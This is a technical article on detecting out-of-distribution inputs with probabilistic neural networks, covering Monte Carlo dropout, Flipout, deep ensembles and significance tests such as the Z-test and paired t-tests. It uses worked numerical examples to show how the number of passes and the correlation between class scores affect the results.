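# Hypothesis tests on the outputs of probabilistic neural networks for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

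## Confidence scores, output distributions and significance tests

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. For example, a model that sorts photographs of cats and dogs will eventually receive a photograph of something else. One group of methods uses probabilistic neural networks, which give a slightly different answer each time they run on the same input. Running the network many times produces a distribution of answers, and a significance test on that distribution can be used to decide whether to trust the answer or flag the input. The main alternative needs much less computation, because it runs an ordinary network once and checks how high the largest class probability is.

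### Why an ordinary classifier always has an answer

A classifier learns from examples labelled with classes from a fixed list. Its final layer outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the output cannot express "none of these". *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) gives the example of a car shown to a network that learned to tell pets apart. The network has to assign all of the probability to the pet classes.

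Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are OOD. *Augmenting Softmax Information* uses the term more narrowly, for inputs whose true label is not among the training classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, also counted weblog text as OOD for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles, although nouns and verbs occur in both. The closed-world assumption is that training covered every class that will ever appear in the model's inputs. One way to try to avoid this assumption is to add a "trash" class for everything else, but Germi, Rahtu and Huttunen (2021), in *Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing*, consider this unworkable in most cases because everything else is too varied to learn.

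The probabilities come from the softmax function. For each class k the network first computes a real number zₖ, the logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax score, which some authors call the softmax response, is the largest class probability in the network's softmax output. A detector based on it accepts the network's answer when the score is above a chosen threshold and flags the input otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method as a baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

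Because of the exponential, the top probability rises quickly as one logit grows. With three classes, logits of (1, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.58, and logits of (4, 0, 0) give 0.96. Any input that pushes one logit a few units above the rest therefore gets a top probability near 1, whether or not it resembles anything in the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the predicted class had an average probability of 91%.

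Noise images scored high, but a randomly chosen digit image scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Images of printed letters had an average top probability of 92%, and digits outscored them 85% of the time. The newspaper tagger did much worse on weblog text, where the average was 93% and the ranking was right only 61% of the time. The score is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is correct, but it is often still a decent way to rank inputs by how suspicious they are.

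Besides the exponential, high scores far from the training data have another cause, which motivates the use of probabilistic networks. Training data constrain a network's function only in the region they cover. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate this with a sketch of a two-class problem. At a point far from the data, passing the single best-fitting function through softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1. But many other functions fit the training data about as well and differ widely at that point, and passing all of them through softmax gives a far less certain result. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, found that the softmax output for an OOD input may be confident, uncertain or anything in between, depending on which of several networks trained on the same data makes the prediction. If the output depends on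 chance in this way, comparing many networks should reveal it.

### Networks that give many outputs for one input

A pass is one run of an input through one version of the network. The outputs of many passes make up the output distribution for that input. The spread is how much these outputs differ, measured, for example, by their standard deviation.

Here, "probabilistic neural network" means a network, or set of networks, whose outputs vary for a fixed input. The term has two other uses. Some authors apply it to any network that outputs a probability distribution over labels, which would include the ordinary softmax classifier. In 1990, Donald Specht used it for a classifier that estimates the density of each class by placing a small bump, or kernel, on every training example. Specht's classifier always returns the same output for a given input and is unrelated to the networks discussed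 here.

The Bayesian neural network is the most principled of them. An ordinary network stores a single number for each weight, the adjustable strength of a connection. A Bayesian network stores a probability distribution for each weight. In principle one starts from a prior distribution over the weights and uses the training data to compute the posterior, which gives the plausibility of every setting of the weights in light of the data. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a network of practical size, so variational methods fit a simpler distribution to it. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use a normal distribution for each weight, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. A training step goes as follows:

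1. Draw a random number ε for each weight from the standard normal distribution.
2. Set the weight to w = μ + σε.
3. Compute the loss with these weights.
4. Adjust μ and σ by gradient descent.

The loss combines the misfit to the training labels with a penalty for moving away from the prior, and the penalty stops σ from shrinking to zero. The network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. At prediction time, each pass draws new values of ε and so runs a slightly different network.

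Drawing separate weights for each input in a batch is expensive, which is why implementations typically draw one perturbation and share it across the whole batch. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a cheap way round this. They draw one base perturbation ΔW for the batch and then give each input n its own random pattern of plus and minus signs, built from two random sign vectors rₙ and sₙ:

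ΔWₙ = ΔW ∘ rₙsₙᵀ

The circle denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. If the perturbations of different weights are independent and symmetric around zero, flipping their signs does not change their distribution, so each input still gets a valid sample from that distribution. A Flipout pass takes roughly twice as long as a pass with one shared perturbation, unless the hardware does the two matrix multiplications in parallel.

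Wen and colleagues designed Flipout to make training less noisy. Germi and colleagues build their classifier from Flipout layers and use the variation at prediction time. Putting n copies of one image into a single batch saves time, but the copies then share the sizes of the perturbations and differ only in the signs. Their outputs are therefore not independent, although the standard test formulas assume that they are. Running the copies in separate batches avoids the problem.

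Monte Carlo dropout takes less work to apply, because a network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, which discourages overfitting. Engineers normally turn dropout off for prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the input through the network T times with a new random set of units switched off each time, and average the results. They show that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a model called a deep Gaussian process.

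Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, question the Bayesian reading of dropout because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas people often fix the dropout rate by hand. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, trace poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates largely to the choice of rate. A higher rate generally widens the spread of predictions on familiar inputs too, so a significance test needs to compare a given spread with the spread the same network shows on in-distribution data.

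Deep ensembles do not use Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train M separate networks on the same full training set. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order, which they found gave enough variation. Training each network on a random resample of the data made performance worse, plausibly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They recommend five networks as a default.

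Whichever kind of network supplies the passes, the prediction is their plain average,

p̄(y | x) = (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

where wₜ stands for the weights in pass t, and T equals M for an ensemble. The cost of a prediction grows in proportion to T, although the passes can run side by side if there is enough hardware. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, drew 500 sets of weights. An ensemble also multiplies the cost of training and storage, so a test on an ensemble often has about five outputs to work with. For Bayesian and dropout networks the number of passes is a question of budget. Extra passes give a sharper picture of the network's output distribution, but they bring no new data about the input.

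### Two inputs with the same average

Averaging the outputs loses information about how much they vary between passes. For example, with two classes, input A might give (0.5, 0.5) on every pass, while input B gives (1, 0) on half the passes and (0, 1) on the other half. Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so any score computed from the average is the same for both.

One such score is the entropy of the average. Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is:

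H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when two classes share the probability equally. To separate A from B one also needs the entropy of each single pass. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, subtract the average entropy of the single passes from the entropy of the average:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

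This difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much one would learn about the weights from the true label.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of single passes | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Standard deviation of the first class's probability | 0 | 0.5 |
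| Maximum softmax score on a single pass | 0.5 | 1 |

Every draw of the weights gives the same prediction for input A, so knowing its true label would provide no information about the weights, whereas knowing the label for input B would be enough to determine which half of the draws to discard.

A's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the input itself. Smith and Gal give the example of a model that predicts coin flips, for which an even split is the best possible answer however much data it has had. B's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of training data, which leaves the weights poorly determined. An OOD input should resemble B, while a badly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should resemble A. A detector based on the entropy of the average would wrongly flag the digit. The last row of the table shows that a detector using the confidence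 score from a single pass would do worse, because it would give B full confidence and flag A, which is the wrong way round if B is the OOD input.

Smith and Gal expand mutual information as a series and find that the leading term is proportional to the variance of the softmax outputs across passes. A test built on standard deviations therefore measures much the same thing as mutual information. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split into two entropies as standard for OOD detection.

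Real cases are less clear-cut than A and B. Mukhoti and colleagues note that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for in-distribution inputs. It describes how often each label occurs for similar inputs, and that frequency doesn't exist for an input the data source never produces. Suppose the pet classifier outputs (0.5, 0.5) for the car on every pass. The formula would then class all the uncertainty as aleatoric, when in fact the detector has missed an OOD input. Agreement between passes is evidence of familiarity only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs make the passes disagree, and the formulas don't guarantee that they will.

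With few passes, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty becomes distorted. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) work out which combinations of the two N passes can produce. Suppose four networks in an ensemble of five output (1, 0) and the fifth outputs (0.9, 0.1). All the uncertainty comes from the one network that differs, so it seems natural to call most of it epistemic. But the average entropy of the single passes is 0.094 bits and the mutual information is only 0.048 bits, so about two thirds of the total counts as aleatoric. Christensen and colleagues show that the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part when all the networks are highly confident. The affected region extends up to an aleatoric value of 1/N bits, so it shrinks as N grows.

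They also trained image classifiers of increasing size with three classes held out as OOD. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks, and the aleatoric measure often detected the held-out classes better than the epistemic one. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are especially misleading if taken literally for a five-member ensemble of large networks.

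Mutual information also faces more basic objections as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites results that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, as such a measure arguably should, and that existing estimators fall to near-random performance once the data contain real ambiguity. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity that presupposes a probability distribution over the weights. An ensemble of five networks trained the ordinary way has no posterior in the strict sense. The quantity computed for such an ensemble is the information between the answer and the choice of ensemble member, which may still be a useful statistic even if the Bayesian interpretation doesn't apply.

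### The parts of a significance test

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, and significance testing offers a disciplined way to set one. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement presumed true until there is strong evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis could be that an input is in-distribution. The test also needs a statistic, a single number computed from the data, perhaps the spread over 100 passes. To learn how the statistic behaves when the null hypothesis is true, one can compute it on a calibration set of in-distribution examples that were not used in training.

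The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. If 10 of 1,000 calibration images show at least as much spread as the new input, its p-value is about 0.01. The significance level α is a cut-off chosen in advance, often 0.05. When the p-value is at or below α, the test rejects the null hypothesis, which here means flagging the input.

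A type I error rejects a true null hypothesis, which here means a false alarm, where an in-distribution input is flagged as OOD. A type II error fails to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means accepting an OOD input. Choosing α limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed OOD inputs. The rate of misses depends on how far the statistic shifts on OOD data, which nobody can know for OOD data they have never seen. For the same reason, a large p-value doesn't show that the input is in-distribution.

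The points in the last two paragraphs depend on the choice of null hypothesis. Germi and colleagues use a different one, that the leading class and a rival class have the same mean output across passes. Their method keeps the answer if it rejects this hypothesis for every rival, and flags the input otherwise. A type I error then means treating the network's preference for a class as real when it is only noise between passes. The two tests can use the same passes and the same 5% level, but the 5% refers to different mistakes, so a 5% level in the comparison of classes does not directly give the share of in-distribution inputs that the method will flag.

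### Measuring a detector across thresholds

Researchers usually compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged at each possible threshold. The area is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher suspicion score than a random in-distribution one. If three in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The percentages quoted above for noise, letters and weblogs were AUROC values.

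FPR95 measures a detector's performance at one point on the curve. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. If the null hypothesis is that the input is in-distribution, FPR95 is the type II error rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. The definition depends on which group an author calls positive. Raina and Schmah treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two versions can differ a good deal for the same detector, so values from papers that use different versions aren't comparable.

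Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 5% flags 90 OOD inputs and 495 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel raise the same concern about AUROC when one group greatly outnumbers the other, so they also report a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

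### Source, statistic and threshold

A detector of this kind involves three logically separate choices. The first is the source of the outputs, which can be an ordinary network run once, a Bayesian network, dropout or an ensemble. The second is the statistic computed from the outputs, such as the maximum softmax score, entropy, mutual information, or a test statistic that compares classes. The third is how to set the threshold, which can come from a textbook table of critical values or from a calibration set. Studies that report only AUROC set no threshold. *Uncertainty-Wizard* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021), a software package, implements part of this separation. A user can run the same trained network with dropout on or off and apply several functions, called quantifiers, to its outputs.

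Published comparisons are often less tidy.

| Study | Source of the outputs | Statistic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Ordinary network, one pass | Maximum softmax score | None fixed; all thresholds compared |
| Germi and colleagues, proposed method | Flipout network, n passes | Z-score of the leading class against each rival | Critical value, varied to draw the curve |
| Germi and colleagues, baseline | Ordinary network, one pass | Maximum softmax score | Varied to draw the curve |
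| Raina and Schmah | Bayesian network with 500 weight samples, and an ordinary network | Entropy, mutual information and several scores based on logits | From in-distribution validation data; results reported as AUROC and FPR95 |

Germi and colleagues compare their method with the softmax response, but the two differ in both the network and the statistic. A better result could come from the significance test or simply from averaging many passes of a Flipout network. Finding out which would require computing the maximum softmax score on the averaged output of that same network. Raina and Schmah's comparison is better controlled, since they apply the same kind of score to a Bayesian network and to its ordinary counterpart. But with 500 training images of digits, the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of test images correctly and the ordinary one 84.2%, so some of its advantage in detection may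 come from being a better classifier.

AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the inputs, so it cannot assess the choice of threshold. Converting a spread into a p-value with a single calibration set keeps that order, apart from ties, so the AUROC stays the same. The conversion can add a known false alarm rate, which one can check by counting how many fresh in-distribution inputs the detector flags at the stated level.

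## Mathematical analysis: testing whether the leading class beats the others

The classifier of Germi and colleagues keeps an answer only if the leading class is ahead of every other class by more than the variation between passes can explain. Suppose an image gets an average score of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog". Over three passes, that lead could be due to chance in the weights drawn, but over three hundred it almost certainly isn't. The test uses a formula from introductory statistics, and much of the method's behaviour can be worked out from it without running a network.

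### The Z-test step by step

The method needs a trained probabilistic network and handles each input as follows:

1. Run the input through the network n times.
2. For each class, compute the mean and the standard deviation of its n scores.
3. Take the class with the highest mean as the potential answer.
4. Compute a two-sample Z-score for this class against each of the other classes.
5. Keep the answer if every Z-score is above a critical value z. Otherwise reject the input.

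For two classes with mean scores m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the Z-score is

Z = (m₁ − m₂ − Δ) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here Δ is the difference that the null hypothesis assumes, which is zero, and n₁ and n₂ both equal n because each pass gives a score for every class. The formula then simplifies to

Z = √n · (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

The denominator of the first formula is a standard error, which estimates how much the difference between the two means would vary across many repetitions of the full set of n passes. If the true means are equal, n is large and the scores are independent, Z follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time. With 8 passes and standard deviations of 0.20 for both cat and dog, the standard error is 0.10, so Z = 0.20/0.10 = 2.00, and the cat class passes its test against the dog class.

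Because every test has to succeed, only the smallest Z-score matters. It usually belongs to the runner-up, but a lower-ranked class can have a smaller one if its scores vary a lot. For example, suppose the leading class averages 0.45 and the runner-up 0.25, both with standard deviations of 0.05, and a third class averages 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Before multiplication by √n, the Z-score is 2.83 for the runner-up and 1.90 for the third class.

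Germi and colleagues give several reasons for the method. A low standard deviation between passes indicates a more certain network, and the Z-score uses this information, which a single pass can't provide. The method doesn't require a particular loss function or activation function, and existing software can turn most modern architectures into probabilistic ones. They also cite Geifman and El-Yaniv's finding that the maximum softmax score outperforms Monte Carlo dropout for rejecting doubtful predictions, but they argue that a probabilistic network can do better if one uses its outputs correctly.

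Their main argument against the maximum softmax score concerns its ceiling. Ordinary networks give a top probability close to 1 to many inputs, so a user who wants to accept very few OOD inputs has to push the threshold towards 1, and above 1 the detector rejects everything. A Z-score has no upper limit. (Accepted inputs are the "positives" in their terminology, so the low false positive ratio that they want for safety applications means few wrongly accepted inputs, not few false alarms.)

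The ceiling by itself seems a weak objection. Replacing the top probability p with p/(1 − p) removes the upper limit but keeps the inputs in the same order, so it can't help a threshold separate them. Ties are the real difficulty, because once one logit is about 17 above the rest, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, and no threshold can distinguish such inputs from each other. The same rounding can make the Z-test formula divide by zero, because the standard deviations are 0 if every pass gives exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the others.

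### What the 5% refers to

The null hypothesis is that two classes have equal mean scores. If the test's assumptions hold, at a 5% level it will wrongly declare a difference for 5% of inputs whose two leading classes have equal means. The level does not limit the false alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution inputs that the test flags. A network that sorts handwritten digits may score one class clearly highest for nearly every image, while a network that sorts dog breeds often gives two similar breeds close scores. At the same 5% level, the Z-test would flag few of the digits and perhaps a large share of the dogs.

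A significant result also leads to accepting the input, whereas in a test for anomalies it leads to flagging it. Moving from the 5% level to 1% raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.58, so the cat image, with its Z-score of 2.00, goes from accepted to rejected. The stricter level therefore produces more flags and more false alarms. A user who took the 1% for a false alarm rate would lower the level to reduce false alarms and increase them instead.

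A Z-score of 1.96 means that if two classes had equal means, a gap at least this large would appear 5% of the time. It doesn't follow that the means differ with 95% probability. Germi and colleagues therefore read too much into the score when they suggest looking Z up in a table of critical values to get the percentage probability that the classes differ. An exact tie between the means would be a coincidence in any case, since they are averages of real numbers from a complicated function. If the null hypothesis is practically always false, the test mainly measures whether there have been enough passes to detect the difference.

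### The effect of the number of passes

For the cat image, Z = 0.707√n, where n is the number of passes. The method rejects the image with 7 passes (Z = 1.87) but accepts it with 8 (Z = 2.00), even though the image and the network are the same.

The table shows the effect of increasing n while the sample means and standard deviations stay at the values in the example. The last column gives the smallest lead that passes the test at a critical value of 1.96 when both standard deviations are 0.20.

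| Passes | Standard deviation between passes | Standard error of each mean | Z for the cat image | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.089 | 1.58 | 0.248 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 2.00 | 0.196 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 3.16 | 0.124 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 7.07 | 0.055 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 15.81 | 0.025 |

More passes reduce the sampling error of the mean, which comes from drawing only n sets of weights. They don't reduce the network's own uncertainty, shown in the second column. If the scores are roughly normal and independent, the dog scores higher than the cat on about 24% of passes, whether one makes 8 passes or 8,000. Extra passes therefore help determine which class the network scores higher on average, but not whether the image resembles anything in the training set.

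As the number of passes n grows, the method eventually accepts every input whose leading means are not exactly tied. It accepts an image with averages of 0.52 and 0.48 and the same standard deviations after 193 passes, although the network barely favors one class. A five-member ensemble, however, would reject the cat. The decision therefore depends on n as well as the critical value, and quoting the critical value alone leaves the rule incomplete. Germi and colleagues don't state the n they used.

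Some other statistics computed from repeated passes, such as entropy and mutual information, converge to fixed values as the number of passes grows. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* computed these with 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 passes to see when they became stable, and settled on 100. Z does not converge to a fixed value. If the true means differ, the factor √n makes it grow without limit, and if they are equal, it keeps varying from one set of passes to the next, however large n is.

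A simple repair is to use the same n for every input and choose the threshold from data instead of from a table of the normal distribution. The factor √n is then the same for all inputs and does not affect their order. A large n is still useful, since a standard deviation estimated from 5 normal values is typically off by about 35%, and one estimated from 100 values by about 7%. But the suitable threshold might be 3 or 30, and there is no longer a particular reason to use 1.96. Used this way, Z is an ordinary score like entropy or the maximum softmax score. Germi and colleagues in effect use it this way when they vary the critical value to draw their curves.

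*Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* uses a closely related score, without reference to statistical significance, to grade breast-cancer tissue into four categories. The system divides the confidence of one run without dropout by the standard deviation of the confidence over 256 dropout passes, and rejects predictions for which the ratio is too low. The thresholds for the four categories, chosen using validation data, are 12.1, 16.2, 11.6 and 21.2. A single critical value for all classes, as in the Z-test, might therefore be too strict for some classes and too lax for others.

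When Z is treated as a score, the natural comparison is with the probability margin. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024) defines this margin as the gap between the highest and second-highest probability, and also defines a version that first averages the probabilities over several passes. For the cat image, the averaged margin is 0.20. When the runner-up has the smallest Z-score, Z is the averaged margin divided by a measure of spread and multiplied by √n, so comparing the two on the same passes would show whether dividing by the spread improves detection.

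It isn't obvious that a higher Z-score means a more trustworthy prediction. Suppose the top two classes have average probabilities of 0.36 and 0.32 for one input, with standard deviations of 0.01, and 0.80 and 0.15 for another, with standard deviations of 0.30. With 10 passes, the first input has a Z-score of 8.9 and the second 4.8. The Z-test therefore ranks the first as more trustworthy, even though the network gives its leading class only 36%. Whether this ranking is sensible depends on whether the user cares more about the first output's stability across passes or the second's larger average lead.

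### Scores that move together

The Z formula assumes that the two sets of scores are independent. Softmax outputs can't all be, because they add up to 1 on every pass, so if one class gains, others have to lose. The variance of the difference between two scores is

s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

where r is the correlation between the scores across passes. The Z-test leaves out the last term. When r is negative, as it tends to be for two classes that compete for the same probability, the true variance is larger than the formula assumes and Z comes out too high.

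Suppose the cat and dog scores have a correlation of −0.8. The standard deviation of their difference is then √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.064) = 0.379. With 8 passes, the corrected statistic is √8 × 0.20/0.379 = 1.49 instead of 2.00, so the method should have rejected the image. Getting above 1.96 would take 14 passes. For truly tied classes with this correlation, the uncorrected test would produce a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%. With only two classes, the correlation is exactly −1 and this rate is about 17%.

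Zero correlation would be a strange assumption for this image. The remaining classes together have an average probability of 0.10. If the cat and dog scores were uncorrelated, the standard deviation of that total would have to be 0.28, close to the maximum of 0.30 for a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.10. The remaining classes would have to receive almost all the probability on a few passes and almost none on the rest.

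A positive correlation causes the opposite error. The scores for two dog breeds may rise and fall together if the network favors dogs on some passes and wolves on others. The Z-test then overstates the variance of the difference and may reject an input for which one breed scores higher than the other on every pass.

A paired test avoids the problem by working with the differences directly. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Dropout*, used one to decide whether a network is certain of a prediction. Their main subject is a form of dropout in which the network itself computes the dropout rates for each input, and they needed a way to compare its uncertainty estimates with those of other kinds of dropout. For each pass they take the difference between the probabilities of the two highest classes. If d̄ is the mean of the n differences and s_d their standard deviation, the statistic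 is

T = √n · d̄ / s_d

If the means are equal, as the null hypothesis states, and the differences are normally distributed, T follows a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution is wider than the normal because s_d is itself an estimate. With 8 passes, its two-sided 5% critical value is 2.36, compared with 1.96 for the normal. Because of the correlation and the wider distribution, the cat image would need 17 passes to count as certain, more than twice as many as under the Z-test.

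Fan and colleagues use an independent test for multi-label networks, where several answers may be right at once. Such a network passes each logit separately through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and the outputs needn't add up to 1. The statistic is

T = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s²/n₁ + s²/n₂)

with a pooled variance s², which is the sum of all squared deviations from the two means divided by n₁ + n₂ − 2. When n₁ and n₂ are equal, this gives the same number as the Z formula. Only the critical value differs. At 8 passes it is 2.14, and using 1.96 instead would raise the error rate for tied classes from 5% to about 7% even without any correlation.

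They justify the independent test by saying that the probabilities are independent given the logits. This is trivially true, since a sigmoid output is determined by its logit. But the test concerns variation across passes, and the logits also vary across passes. They all depend on the same dropout pattern, so switching off a unit that supports both "water" and "waves" lowers both probabilities. The paired test would be safer here too, because it is valid with or without correlation. With 20 passes, the number used in the handwritten-digit experiments, it raises the critical value only from 2.02 to 2.09.

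Both t-tests assume normal distributions, which is questionable for probabilities near 0 or 1 because they can vary freely in only one direction. Fan and colleagues checked this assumption with Q–Q plots, which compare sorted values with those expected from a normal distribution. They examined some randomly picked cases, with 20 points per plot, and found most outputs approximately normal. Twenty points can reveal gross departures from normality but show little about the tails. They also tried the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which doesn't assume normality, and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring about the shape of the distributions, but the rank-sum test also treats the two samples as independent, so it doesn't address the correlation between them.

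Fan and colleagues prefer a test to entropy or mutual information because it's often unclear how large an entropy has to be before a prediction counts as uncertain, whereas a p-value leads naturally to a yes-or-no decision. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the uncertainty that the familiar cut-off of 0.05 corresponds to depends on the number of passes, and one would have to choose that number on other grounds. For the cat image with a correlation of −0.8, the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.18 with 8 passes, 0.03 with 20 and less than 0.00001 with 100.

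### Choosing the leader from the passes that test it

The Z-test uses the same scores to identify the leading class and then to test whether it leads. Statisticians are normally suspicious of this. If ten classes all have a true mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, then over 8 passes the highest of the ten sample means will be about 0.21 on average, by chance. Testing that class against one chosen at random would produce far too many significant results.

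Germi and colleagues require the leading class to beat every rival, which protects their test against leads that arise by chance. In the ten-class example, chance also raises the runner-up's mean, to an expected value of about 0.17. The leader needs a gap of 0.196 to pass, but the expected gap is about 0.04.

The exact error rate depends on how many classes are tied for the lead. If two tied classes have independent scores, each beats the other by at least 1.96 standard errors in 2.5% of cases, so the leader passes the test in 5% of cases. This is the two-sided level, so selecting the leader does not inflate the error rate as long as 1.96 is treated as a 5% threshold. Treating the test as one-sided at 2.5%, on the grounds that the leader can only be ahead, would understate the error rate by a factor of two. With three tied classes of equal spread, the chance that one of them beats both of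 the others by this margin is only about 1.4%, and it falls further as more classes join the tie.

One could also choose the leading class using half of the passes and test it on the other half. This makes the one-sided interpretation valid but halves the number of passes available for the test. For this method, how the leader is selected matters much less than the correlation between classes, and both matter much less than the choice of null hypothesis.

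### Comparing whole distributions

The tests so far ask about means. One can instead ask how much the scores of two classes overlap across passes. Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Bhattacharyya coefficient for uncertainty quantification in deep neural networks*, take this approach, applied to the two most probable classes. If f₁(v) and f₂(v) are the probability densities of the two classes' scores, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is

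BC = ∫₀¹ √(f₁(v) · f₂(v)) dv

It is 0 when the distributions don't overlap and 1 when they are identical, so a high value means uncertainty. *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation* (Camarasa, Bos and colleagues, 2021) reports that the measure's inventors recommend it over variance partly because the fixed range makes it easier to interpret. Variance also doesn't show which classes are competing. Two classes with a standard deviation of 0.05 each are well separated if their means are 0.80 and 0.15, and hard to tell apart if their means are 0.50 and 0.45, but the average variance is the same in both cases.

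The coefficient doesn't grow with the number of passes. More passes improve the estimates of the two densities, so the estimated overlap converges to its true value. If the scores for the cat image are normally distributed, the coefficient is exp(−0.125), or about 0.88. This overlap is high, but the difference can still be "significant" in the Z-test because that test compares the means.

There is a close link between the two measures, though. For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations,

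BC = exp(−Z²/(4n))

With n fixed, the coefficient falls whenever Z rises, so the two rank inputs in the same order. Camarasa and colleagues also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, summed over both directions. Under the same assumptions, this sum equals 2Z²/n and gives the same order again. Any practical difference between these measures must come from unequal spreads, non-normal distributions, or estimation errors.

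The shape of the score distributions can matter a good deal. Suppose one class gets about 0.40 on every pass, while another gets 0.60 on half of the passes and 0.20 on the other half, with any remaining probability spread thinly over many other classes. Both means are about 0.40, so Z is about zero and the Z-test rejects the input. The two sets of scores never overlap, so the coefficient is 0, its value for complete certainty. The Z-test gives the better result here, because each class leads on half of the passes.

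The coefficient also does not account for which scores come from the same pass. If one class scores exactly 0.10 higher than another in every pass, but both scores vary widely between passes, their distributions overlap heavily. A paired test would detect the consistent difference.

Estimating a density from few passes is also difficult. A common approach sorts the scores into bins, so the result depends on the bin width. With five ensemble members and narrow bins, two classes can easily share no bin even if their true distributions are the same, which would give a coefficient of 0. The measure therefore suits dropout and Bayesian networks, which can produce more passes with little computation, better than small ensembles. On scans of the carotid artery, Camarasa and colleagues found that the entropy of the average and mutual information ranked misclassified points better than the coefficient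 did.

### Confident agreement and honest ambiguity

A pet classifier might label a photograph of a car as a cat. Suppose its scores average about 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", each with a standard deviation of 0.02 across passes. With 10 passes, Z is about 95, and the method accepts the answer. Correcting for correlation doesn't help, because even a correlation of −1 only reduces the statistic to 67. A threshold high enough to reject this car would probably also reject a large share of genuine pets. The t-tests and the overlap measure fail in the same way, since they all measure competition between classes and there is none here.

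An ambiguous in-distribution input has the opposite problem. The badly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has averages of 0.49 and 0.47 and standard deviations of 0.10. With 10 passes, Z is 0.45 and the method rejects the digit. Rejecting it is reasonable because nobody can tell which digit it is, but it's a false alarm for OOD detection.

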